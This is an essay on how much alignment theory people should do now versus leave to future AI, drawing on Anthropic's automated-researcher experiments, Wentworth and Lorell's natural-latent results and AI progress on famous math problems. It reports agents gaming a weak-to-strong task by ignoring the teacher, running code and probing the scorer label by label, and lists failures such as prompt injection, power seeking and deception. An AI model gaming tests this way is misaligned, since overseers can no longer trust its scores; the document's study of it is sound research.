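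Adding copies of an AI may help less than it seems, even when the work can be done in parallel. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that large numbers of researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine them. Claude agents had trouble with this when formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. They lost track of the project as it grew, and worked well together only after the team moved them to a platform that showed the proof as a graph of theorems, with which ones were proved and what each depended on. The platform could show this graph because mathematicians already knew how the proof went.

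Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. Human theory may therefore contain an idea that none of the copies would have had, a benefit that the speed calculation leaves out.

Some of the reasons theory is serial for people may not apply to AI. New copies can start with everything the previous ones knew, so nobody has to wait for a new generation to grow up and be trained. But AI would still have to see how one definition fails before it could think of the next. Theorists who want to save AI as much time as possible should probably work on the longest chain of such steps rather than on side questions.

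### What if the early work is wrong?

Charbel-Raphaël's worry about entrenching bad ideas applies to agent foundations if the field is heading in the wrong direction. This is a more serious objection than wasted effort, because misleading early work wastes not only its author's time but also time later, when there may be very little left.

Suppose a good seed saves AI five weeks and a bad one misdirects it for 20 weeks. On time alone, the seed is worth writing only if it has more than an 80% chance of being good. Few people would be that confident in an unfinished theory of agency. If fixed steps mean that a good seed saves seven months, the chance only has to be above about 40%.

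Fast AI should also discover most dead ends quickly. If an approach fails visibly, AI would need two weeks to rule out what would take people two years. Flawed starting points are dangerous when the flaw is hard to see, as with a definition of "correctable" that allows elegant theorems but doesn't fully capture what people mean by the word.

One precaution is to have some copies work on the question without seeing the seed, and to give others a rival seed. With hundreds of thousands of copies, this would take only a small share of them. It might also show whether the seed helps at all. It may not, since human ideas did not help the automated researchers in an Anthropic experiment. If the seed is a conjecture, people can compare the groups by their proofs, but if it is a choice of definition, somebody still has to judge which answer is better, and may favour the one that looks familiar.

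Charbel-Raphaël suggested giving future AI less guidance but of higher quality, perhaps about method or verification. That is still seeding, and probably a safer form of it. For example, giving AI a test that any good definition of correctability must pass commits it to much less than giving it a favoured definition.

The last objection was that researchers who have spent years on long-horizon theory would naturally look for reasons why it still matters, and the seeding argument gives them one. Another commenter, Haiku, called it "just cope". This is a fair reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and people who want to drop a frustrating subject have a motive to reject it. Looking at what theorists do may be more informative. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that work meant for AI agents to continue calls for different priorities from work meant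 for people to finish. A theorist who adopts the argument and changes nothing about their research probably adopted it more to justify that research than to plan it.

### Does the calculation work for concepts?

Calculating whether to wait requires an estimate of how fast AI is improving at the task. Paleka could propose a rate for coding because coding tools had improved steadily for years, but he noted that AI had improved more slowly at "soft" skills such as generating ideas. By May 2026, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* concluded that everything was in place to automate the engineering side of AI development. It described AI producing creative ideas for new lines of research as something still to prepare for, if scaling trends continued.

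How much a project gains from waiting depends on the kind of work it involves. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described hypotheses and planning as vital but taking relatively little of a project's time. Suppose coding is 80% of such a project. At Paleka's rate, a two-year wait cuts the coding to a quarter, which brings the total work to 0.2 + 0.8/4, or 40% of the original. If coding is 10% of a theory project, the same wait cuts the total to 92.5%, which is hardly worth the delay.

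Proving theorems takes much less human effort than when Paleka wrote, so theory projects now have more to gain from AI. David Africa tentatively estimated in 2026 that automation of well-scoped theoretical work might lag behind empirical machine learning by six to twelve months, and mathematical results from later that year suggest that any lag was short. A theorist with a precise lemma to prove will now usually do better to hand it to AI, or to wait a few months if current models fail. Theorists can't yet apply the formula to choosing definitions and questions, because nobody has a trend line for AI's progress on those tasks.

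AI may soon get good at that as well, but Kennedy warned against counting on such advances in the original case. In a passage quoted by the blog Centauri Dreams, he wrote that travellers would be wrong to delay in the hope of a breakthrough that the known growth rate doesn't predict. The analogy also fails because an early theory can help later researchers, even if they end up replacing it, while an early spaceship does nothing to speed up the ship that overtakes it.

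A more cautious version of the argument for waiting involves a pause, in which governments or companies would agree to stop short of superintelligence and have AI work on alignment in the meantime. This would give theory much more time to produce useful results, so it might seem best to do urgent work now and turn to theory once a pause is certain.

Waiting until a pause begins would work well if the pause is long. If it takes two years to train people who can direct and judge AI's work on agent foundations, starting from nothing would use up a fifth of a ten-year pause, but an 18-month pause would end before they were ready. AI tutors might shorten the training, but people would still need practice at noticing when a theory has gone wrong. Nobody is likely to know at the start how long a pause will last, so it makes sense to keep at least a small group of theorists at work beforehand.

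Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives reasons both to leave work for AI and to do it now. It estimates that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. People who can do such work directly have the most influence towards the shorter end of that range, which is a reason for them to put urgent problems first. But the note adds that not all work aimed at longer timelines can be "costlessly deferred". Training theorists seems a clear example of work that can't be, although proving their theorems can increasingly be left for AI to do later.

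## What have AI systems contributed to alignment research so far?

AI systems have contributed most to alignment research where a score or a proof assistant could show whether an idea worked. The best-documented cases are two Anthropic experiments in which teams of Claude agents found better ways to train smaller models. In theoretical work, the clearest results are a proof of one conjecture and a counterexample to another, both of which people had already stated precisely.

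### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate that situation with two of today's models. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model is trained on those labels. Ideally the stronger model ends up better than the weak one, because the labels only have to bring out abilities the stronger model already has.

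Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had Claude agents look for better ways to do this. The weak model had about half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and the measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

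The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student that scored 65% would have a PGR of 0.25.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, for a total of 800 agent-hours. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Their best method reached 0.97, and the whole effort cost about $18,000.

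The researchers had expected some of the methods to fail. One of these checked how well each of the teacher's labels fitted the way the strong model already grouped the examples internally. It then trained the student on only the best-fitting half and scored 0.75.

The comparison with people somewhat overstates how well the agents did. The two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, so they chose their methods partly by how well those methods scored on the test itself.

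Results on other tasks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics for the best method and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were poor for code.

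Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect they drew out the model's initial preferences too crudely, so a better attempt might have worked.

The agents also found ways around the task. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, where the student was supposed to predict whether a program worked, an agent ran the program instead. Agents also recovered some of the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

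The agents did much better when people assigned them different starting directions. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents its own direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and ran another nine without any. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Their final score was almost three times the human baseline but well below the directed team's 0.97.

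These starting points were deliberately vague, so they probably helped by adding variety rather than expertise. More detailed guidance made the results worse. In smaller development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many sounded principled but didn't work, and the agents wasted effort on them instead of changing direction. A fixed workflow also held the agents back.

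In this research, people chose the problem, decided how to measure success, built the tests and tried to close the loopholes. They also proposed directions, which Clark (2026) described in *Import AI 454* as their only meaningful role. That seems to leave out most of what they did. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck as agents take over proposing and trying ideas.

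### Reducing ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied a similar approach to ten faults that a deployed model might plausibly have:

| Failure | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
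| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
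| Reward hacking | Games a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose three to five sets of test questions and an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another Claude model checked their code for cheating.

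Each benchmark measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. This rewards methods that help on every benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also helped with almost every failure in open-ended audits, in which another model invents conversations meant to bring out the failure.

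The improvements may have come with losses in other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but their samples were so small that the check could have missed a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and for five of the failures they fell by roughly 10 to 12 points.

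Agents given only one benchmark for a fault mostly learned to improve the score on that benchmark. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark to improve, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each working on a different benchmark, and on average almost none of the improvement carried over.

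The study also included a trial closer to how developers might eventually use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap in the audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether gains like this persist after lengthy further training on other tasks.

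### Comparing the agents with researchers

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and use AI to search for papers and help write it up, but the concept had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures.

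The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea. For three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, and they paid the researchers $150.

The comparison was unequal, as they acknowledge. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't fix them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the top result among that many is usually due partly to luck. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have produced stronger ideas.

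On deception, the agents' advantage over humans depends heavily on which ideas are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. But the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human idea. Both methods trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure.

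### Human ideas as starting points

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the researchers' ideas would help the agents get started. They ran 30 teams that each began with one human idea, and 30 that chose their own direction, on the same seven failures. Teams with a human idea had to implement it faithfully and then try to improve it, but could switch to something else after giving it a fair try. Both groups reached similar scores.

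Giving each agent in a team a different human idea didn't help either. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams with five human ideas, one shared idea or none, and ran each version seven times. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error. Five ideas gave the agents a wider mix of methods at first, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, all the teams were mostly trying variations on a single approach.

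This looks inconsistent with the earlier experiment, in which different starting points helped a lot. The difference may be that the newer agents began with a survey of published methods, which already gave them a range of promising places to start. Variety also seems to have mattered less this time, since teams that explored more widely did not score higher.

The human ideas may also have been too similar to what the agents would have tried anyway. AI judges scored ideas for novelty out of 100. For sycophancy, the human ideas averaged 36 and the agents' winning methods scored 39. For power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42. A more unusual idea might have made more difference, but we can't tell from these tests.

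The result counts against one kind of seeding, which is adding another promising method to an area that already has a large literature. It is much weaker evidence about whether human groundwork helps in general. Chen and colleagues point out that every team read the same published research, which consists mostly of human ideas. When they removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. This was only one run, but 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy built on a technique from a 2023 paper, which in a sense seeded them.

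A theorist working on a neglected question may be in a very different position, because when there are few papers to survey, a page of notes could contain most of what an AI system has to go on. The human ideas in the experiment were also all ways to improve a score that somebody else had already defined. In foundational research, the most useful seed might be a definition or a test, which would serve the same purpose as the experiment's benchmarks. The runs with a single benchmark suggest that improving the tests can matter much more than proposing where to start.

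The failures in the study are also unusually easy to work on because benchmarks for them already exist. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic says it chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because it had a single objective measure, which most alignment problems lack. The experiments therefore give little indication of how well the agents would do if asked what "deception" should mean for a system unlike any yet tested.

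### What theorists have seen

Theorists with an exact conjecture can get a similarly clear signal from Lean. Recent work on natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell use to study when one agent's concepts translate into another's, illustrates how much this helps.

John Wentworth described his experience with AI several times during 2026. In about March, he wrote, without naming a model, that David Lorell tried to hand something to a language model at least once a day. He found models most useful as an improved search engine for finding known facts relevant to their work. They could occasionally complete a technical proof by combining a few such facts, but they were "almost always useless" for anything novel.

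Around mid-year, after the release of Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, someone asked whether the new models were better. Wentworth replied that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been speeding up their programming dramatically even before Fable. Otherwise, he still saw the models mostly as an improved search engine. Lorell was testing both models and said it was too early to judge.

By August, Wentworth was more positive, writing that language models had begun to speed up meaningful parts of the work in roughly the past four months. Claude Code now wrote the code for his day-to-day experiments, though he still found its interpretations of the results and its suggestions for next steps mostly useless. He was also about 80% confident that two mathematical problems for which he and Lorell had offered bounties had been solved, both with heavy use of language models and Lean.

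### A proof and a counterexample

One of the problems was the conjecture that for every approximate natural latent, there is another that is about as good and that each observation nearly determines. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they had already spent about 20 hours on Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof before they found the fatal flaw. They then tried to prove the conjecture themselves, but got only most of the way to a proof for one special case, in which both observations are like fair coin flips. They guessed that an automated prover might manage it "in the next year or two".

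It took less than a year. Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of working with the latest models, and in August 2026 he published a proof in Lean. It shows that the second latent's total error is never more than 1771 times that of the first. The failed human proof had claimed a factor of 9.

With C that large, the theorem has little practical use. Suppose the first latent has a total error of 0.001 bits. The theorem guarantees that the second has an error of at most about 1.8 bits. For two yes-or-no observations, you could do better with a "latent" that never changes, since its error can't be more than one bit. Other contributors, several of them also working with AI, later brought C below 7, which cuts the maximum error in this example to 0.007 bits. Another calculation showed that C has to be greater than 2, so it can't be lowered much further.

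The proof was hard even with language models. Another theorist had spent about two weeks encouraging Fable to prove much the same result, then a week trying to get a formal version. He gave up after Fable had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, because he couldn't tell how much of the argument was sound.

Wentworth had not read Lorell's proof when he wrote about it. He has described models' work on proofs as trying a huge number of things with very little of the kind of thinking he does himself. Lean makes this workable by rejecting the attempts that fail. Anthropic similarly suggested that the volume of its agents' ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. Both approaches depend on an easy and reliable way to reject bad ideas.

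The other bounty concerned what Wentworth and Lorell call redunds. A variable is a redund of two observations if either observation alone tells you as much about it as both together. They conjectured that any two observations have a maximal redund, which contains roughly all the information in any other redund. The error would be at most a fixed multiple of the error allowed for the other redunds. In 2026 Grisha Pochuev found a counterexample.

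Suppose the first observation is a random string of 1,000 bits. The second is a copy of that string, but with a small probability ε it is blank instead. Any single bit of the string is then nearly a redund. The second observation gives you the bit unless it is blank, so on average the first observation adds only ε bits of information about it.

A maximal redund has to include all 1,000 of these bits. If it still includes them when the second observation is blank, the errors add up to about 1,000ε, and this total grows without limit as the string gets longer. If it instead leaves the bits out whenever the second observation is blank, it reveals that the copy is missing, which can't be determined from the first observation. For small enough ε, the resulting error also exceeds any fixed multiple of ε. Pochuev's proof shows that no compromise between these options works either.

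Wentworth was mostly convinced, and judged the counterexample worth $300 of the $500 bounty. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to AI, because a commenter had already sketched a related counterexample in 2025. The sketch also combined many small redunds until the errors became too large, but the commenter hadn't worked out the details.

Both results are real contributions to alignment theory, but in each case people had supplied the concepts and the exact question. It is also uncertain how important the questions are. Wentworth and Lorell had high hopes for the theorem about latents, but one person who had used AI extensively to improve it didn't think it was particularly important for the wider research agenda.

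### Is AI now making progress in theory?

Resolution's founders are more optimistic than Wentworth's early reports would suggest. They argue that the best AI systems can now make "nontrivial theoretical progress", and that theorists have more ways to check whether they are right than people trying to raise a benchmark score. Their grant announcement doesn't name a result that supports this, and they have a stake in the claim because they raised the money partly to automate theory.

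Lorell's proof is a good reason to take the claim seriously. He also thinks his way of working is roughly what Resolution is doing. If theoretical progress includes proving a conjecture that had stumped several researchers, AI has made some. Wentworth's complaint in August was mainly about interpreting results and choosing what to do next, and the proof doesn't show that AI has become good at either.

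There are few other well-documented examples in alignment theory. Summaries of recent work on ARC's blog describe progress on estimating what neural networks will do and don't mention help from AI, but they are only a few lines long and could easily have left it out. Wentworth's August report came before many of the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so current models are probably better at proving exact conjectures than the ones he used. Those results are weaker evidence that models have become better at suggesting what to study next.

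## What do famous lists of open problems show about work left for later solvers?

Alignment theory is too young to show how much early groundwork helps the people who later finish the work. Mathematics has a longer record. Its lists of unsolved problems go back more than a century, and many of the solvers came decades after the lists were published. A list is a minimal form of groundwork, since it draws attention to questions and usually states them exactly but leaves out most of the theory a solver will need.

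### Hilbert's 23 problems

The German mathematician David Hilbert presented the most famous list in Paris in 1900. Some of his problems were exact questions, and others were closer to research programmes.

In his tenth problem, posed in 1900, David Hilbert asked for a procedure that could tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Nobody in 1900 could have proved this, even though the question looks exact. Anyone who found a working procedure could have shown it to people without defining "procedure" in general, but proving that none exists requires that definition, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing only provided in 1936.

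In his second problem, Hilbert asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Gerhard Gentzen did prove arithmetic consistent in 1936, but he needed a principle that goes beyond its usual axioms, and experts still disagree about whether this is what Hilbert wanted. Hilbert's question was based on the assumption that a certain kind of proof was possible. It was still useful, because Gödel found out what was wrong with that assumption.

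Hilbert's sixth problem was to put physics on an axiomatic basis, starting with probability and mechanics. He didn't say how to tell when it was solved, and physics has changed a great deal since. People made progress by picking out precise questions within the problem. Andrey Kolmogorov published axioms for probability in 1933, and in 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived equations of fluid flow from the motion of colliding particles, a step Hilbert had mentioned.

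### Problems with prizes

Paul Erdős offered cash prizes for answers to many of his questions, mostly between $25 and a few thousand dollars. The amount showed roughly how hard he thought a question was. He paid Endre Szemerédi $1,000 for proving that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers also contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. A lemma from that proof became a standard tool for studying large networks.

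Someone also had to maintain the list of Erdős's problems. The website that collects them lists 1,179, ranging from minor curiosities to central open problems, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, worked out the most sensible version of each ambiguous one. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", some because people rediscovered proofs that were already years old.

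In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Until 2026 only one had fallen. A Taiwanese news report, 陳 (2026), in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, sets out where they stood at the end of November:

| Problem | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Poincaré conjecture | Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude proved it in November 2026, in Lean |
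| Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI's agents proved in September 2026 that a fluid under a specially designed force can "blow up"; Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster have announced a proof without the force, but have yet to publish a key computation |
| Yang–Mills theory and the mass gap | OpenAI proved in October 2026 that the theory exists; the mass gap is open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |
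| Hodge conjecture | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |
| P versus NP | Open |

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for any of the 2026 results. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance among mathematicians. On December 4, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" and looked ahead to the work of understanding it.

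The Navier–Stokes result shows that even a carefully written problem can have a specification gap. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, and that OpenAI's agents established the two that amount to a disproof. Both let the solver choose a smooth force to push the fluid. According to 陳, critics called this a loophole because the force had to be specially designed. Experts had 26 years to read that wording. They could accept the outcome because it is still interesting mathematics and people can go on to study fluids without a force.

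Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is closer to what seeding is supposed to achieve. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced a way of gradually smoothing out a curved shape, which he hoped would prove the conjecture, but he got stuck on what happens when part of the shape pinches off. Perelman solved that problem and finished the proof. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) recounts that Perelman then declined the $1 million prize, objecting that Hamilton had received no share of the credit. Hamilton's programme, which began about 18 years before the prize was created, probably contributed far more to the solution than the prize did.

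### A list or a framework?

The Weil conjectures lie somewhere between a list of questions and an unfinished theory. André Weil published them in 1949. They concern equations in finite number systems, such as the remainders after division by a prime p. For a suitable equation in two unknowns, Weil had already proved that the number of solutions N (including any "at infinity") satisfies

|N − (p + 1)| ≤ 2g√p

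If you let the unknowns be complex numbers instead, the solutions form a surface, and g is the number of holes in it. With one hole and p = 101, there must be between 82 and 122 solutions. Surprisingly, the holes in a smooth surface limit the number of solutions in remainders. Weil conjectured that something similar holds for equations in any number of unknowns.

He also saw what might explain it. Topologists had a tool called cohomology for counting the holes in a shape, and the conjectures would mostly follow if someone could make a version that worked in finite number systems, which did not yet exist. Alexander Grothendieck and others built one in the 1960s, and Pierre Deligne used it to prove the last of the conjectures in 1974, without relying on the further unproved conjectures that Grothendieck had planned to use.

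Weil's conjectures helped shape the new theory because they specified what it had to deliver. Anyone proposing a new kind of cohomology could check whether it gave the right counts for equations already solved. Much of the later work was finding definitions. Jean-Pierre Serre's paper on coherent sheaves was an important step towards Grothendieck's theory, but a list of only solved problems would not have included it. According to a story Bessis repeats in *The fall of the theorem economy*, Serre said that writing the paper took no thinking because everything fell so naturally into place.

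### What AI has done with the lists

AI developers now use lists of problems as tests, but they often don't report how many attempts failed. First Proof, the February test, had ten unpublished lemmas, so successes could be counted out of a known total. According to OpenAI's account of its submissions, the company first expected its proof of problem 2 to hold up, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. For the next round, in June, Abouzaid and Srivastava ran the tests themselves, giving AI systems ten new problems and obtaining referee reports on the answers (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

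Google DeepMind's formal-conjectures is a public collection of open problems, many posed by Erdős, that are already written in Lean so solvers don't have to translate them. But it is easy to make mistakes when stating a problem without proving it, because people may not notice a missing condition until someone attempts a proof. In November 2025, Aristotle proved the collection's version of Erdős problem 124, which was the easier of two versions Erdős had published. Aristotle is the system that later wrote the Lean proof for problem 728.

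In Epoch AI's collection of 50 open problems, a special program can check a proposed solution to each one. Such checking works best when the answer is an object, such as a large grid of numbers with certain properties. By August 2026, AI had solved three of the problems, mostly less interesting ones, according to Understanding AI.

The counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture came in May. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to then. OpenAI's ten results followed on August 1. Three of them answered questions from Erdős, and another proved that non-sofic groups exist, settling a central question in group theory, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*.

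OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for the ten solutions comes to $200 each, but the company called them "a selection", in a passage quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, and the number of failures is uncertain. *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), on a mathematician's blog, repeated a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. That would be a 2% success rate, consistent with Understanding AI's guess of at most 1% to 5%. If failures cost as much as successes, 500 attempts would come to $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. That is 50 times as much as $200, but still far less than paying a mathematician for a year.

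In September, OpenAI had a newer model attempt all six remaining Millennium problems, and it solved Navier–Stokes. The Pioneer reports that up to 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Daily Baltic reports an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If the failures cost the same,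 each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the overall effect by starting from the problems instead of the announcements. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and then checked which ones had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Nor was AI mainly finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the past decade.

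### The list, the statement or the theory?

An exact statement, a place on a famous list and a large literature don't explain why so many problems were solved in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis had been stated exactly since 1859, was on both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's, and had a vast literature. The difference in 2026 was that the solver was AI, though these three factors might still help explain which problems it solved.

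Lists of open problems seem to matter mainly because they influence which problems people try. OpenAI started on the Millennium problems on September 1, after rumours that two of them had been solved, and it tried the six that were left. A clear target and a rival were enough for it to commit millions of dollars. But once someone has posed a problem to a capable model, the problem doesn't seem to need earlier fame to be solved. The First Proof problems had never been on a public list before the test, and AI still solved about half of them.

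A clear problem statement isn't enough either, since OpenAI's model failed on more than 90% of the problems in October. But it can be all that a person needs to supply. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026), a mathematician at Ohio State University, describes having Claude choose the three problems most suitable for an AI to attempt from a published list in algebraic combinatorics. Claude and GPT-6 Astra then apparently solved two of the three within a few hours. Anderson contributed no mathematics and mostly told them to keep going.

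Anderson's models had presumably learned much of the relevant mathematics from existing papers, and the AI proofs whose origins people have traced rely on earlier human work. Roman Sauer recognised some of his own in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335 from October. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper. Both solutions used the trick and the two papers, although the problems had very little to do with each other. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", and the creativity seems to have been in seeing where the trick would work.

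The most celebrated October proof has a similar history. Under the Riemann hypothesis, certain zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing region near 1. The 199-page paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but Leech and colleagues note that its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

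Alpöge also supplied direction for the full Riemann proof. He says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). This is some evidence for Vladimir_Nesov's view that people direct AI better along lines they already understand. But it is a single case, told by one of the participants, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found the route alone.

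AI can also build the theory it needs. In October OpenAI's model proved that no procedure exists for the version of Hilbert's tenth problem that allows fractions as solutions, just as none exists for the original. The usual plan had been to find a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, which would reduce the question to Matiyasevich's theorem, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof avoids that step and relies on two other new results from the same release. Decades of surrounding theory clearly helped AI in 2026, but this example suggests that people needn't supply all the theory that is still missing.

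### Which problems get onto a list

All of this evidence comes from problems that somebody thought worth writing down. Hilbert and the Clay Institute chose questions that good mathematicians already cared about, and many of those questions would therefore have attracted solvers without the lists. Hilbert's list is also famous partly because it did well. In 2008 DARPA, the US military's research agency, published 23 mathematical challenges, and far fewer people remember them. They included the Riemann hypothesis and "the mathematics of the brain", which has no agreed statement to prove.

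Ranking problems by how often papers mention them has the same bias. Papers mention a problem often because many people have worked on it, and their work gives AI more to build on. The 32% figure is therefore a good measure of how AI did on the questions mathematicians talk about most, but a poor guide to how it would do on a neglected one. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has AI models compare problems in pairs and pick the more important one. October's release included apparent proofs of 90 of those 500, according to Leech and colleagues. But fame is one of the criteria, and every entry has to be a specific mathematical question, which would exclude much of agent foundations.

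Solvers select again when they decide what to attempt and what to announce. Anderson's two out of three came from problems Claude had picked as promising. Left to Solve, a website that offers 57,410 open problems to anyone's AI agents, helps with selective announcement by publishing failed attempts and why they failed. Only 1,939 of its problems, about 3%, have a statement in Lean.

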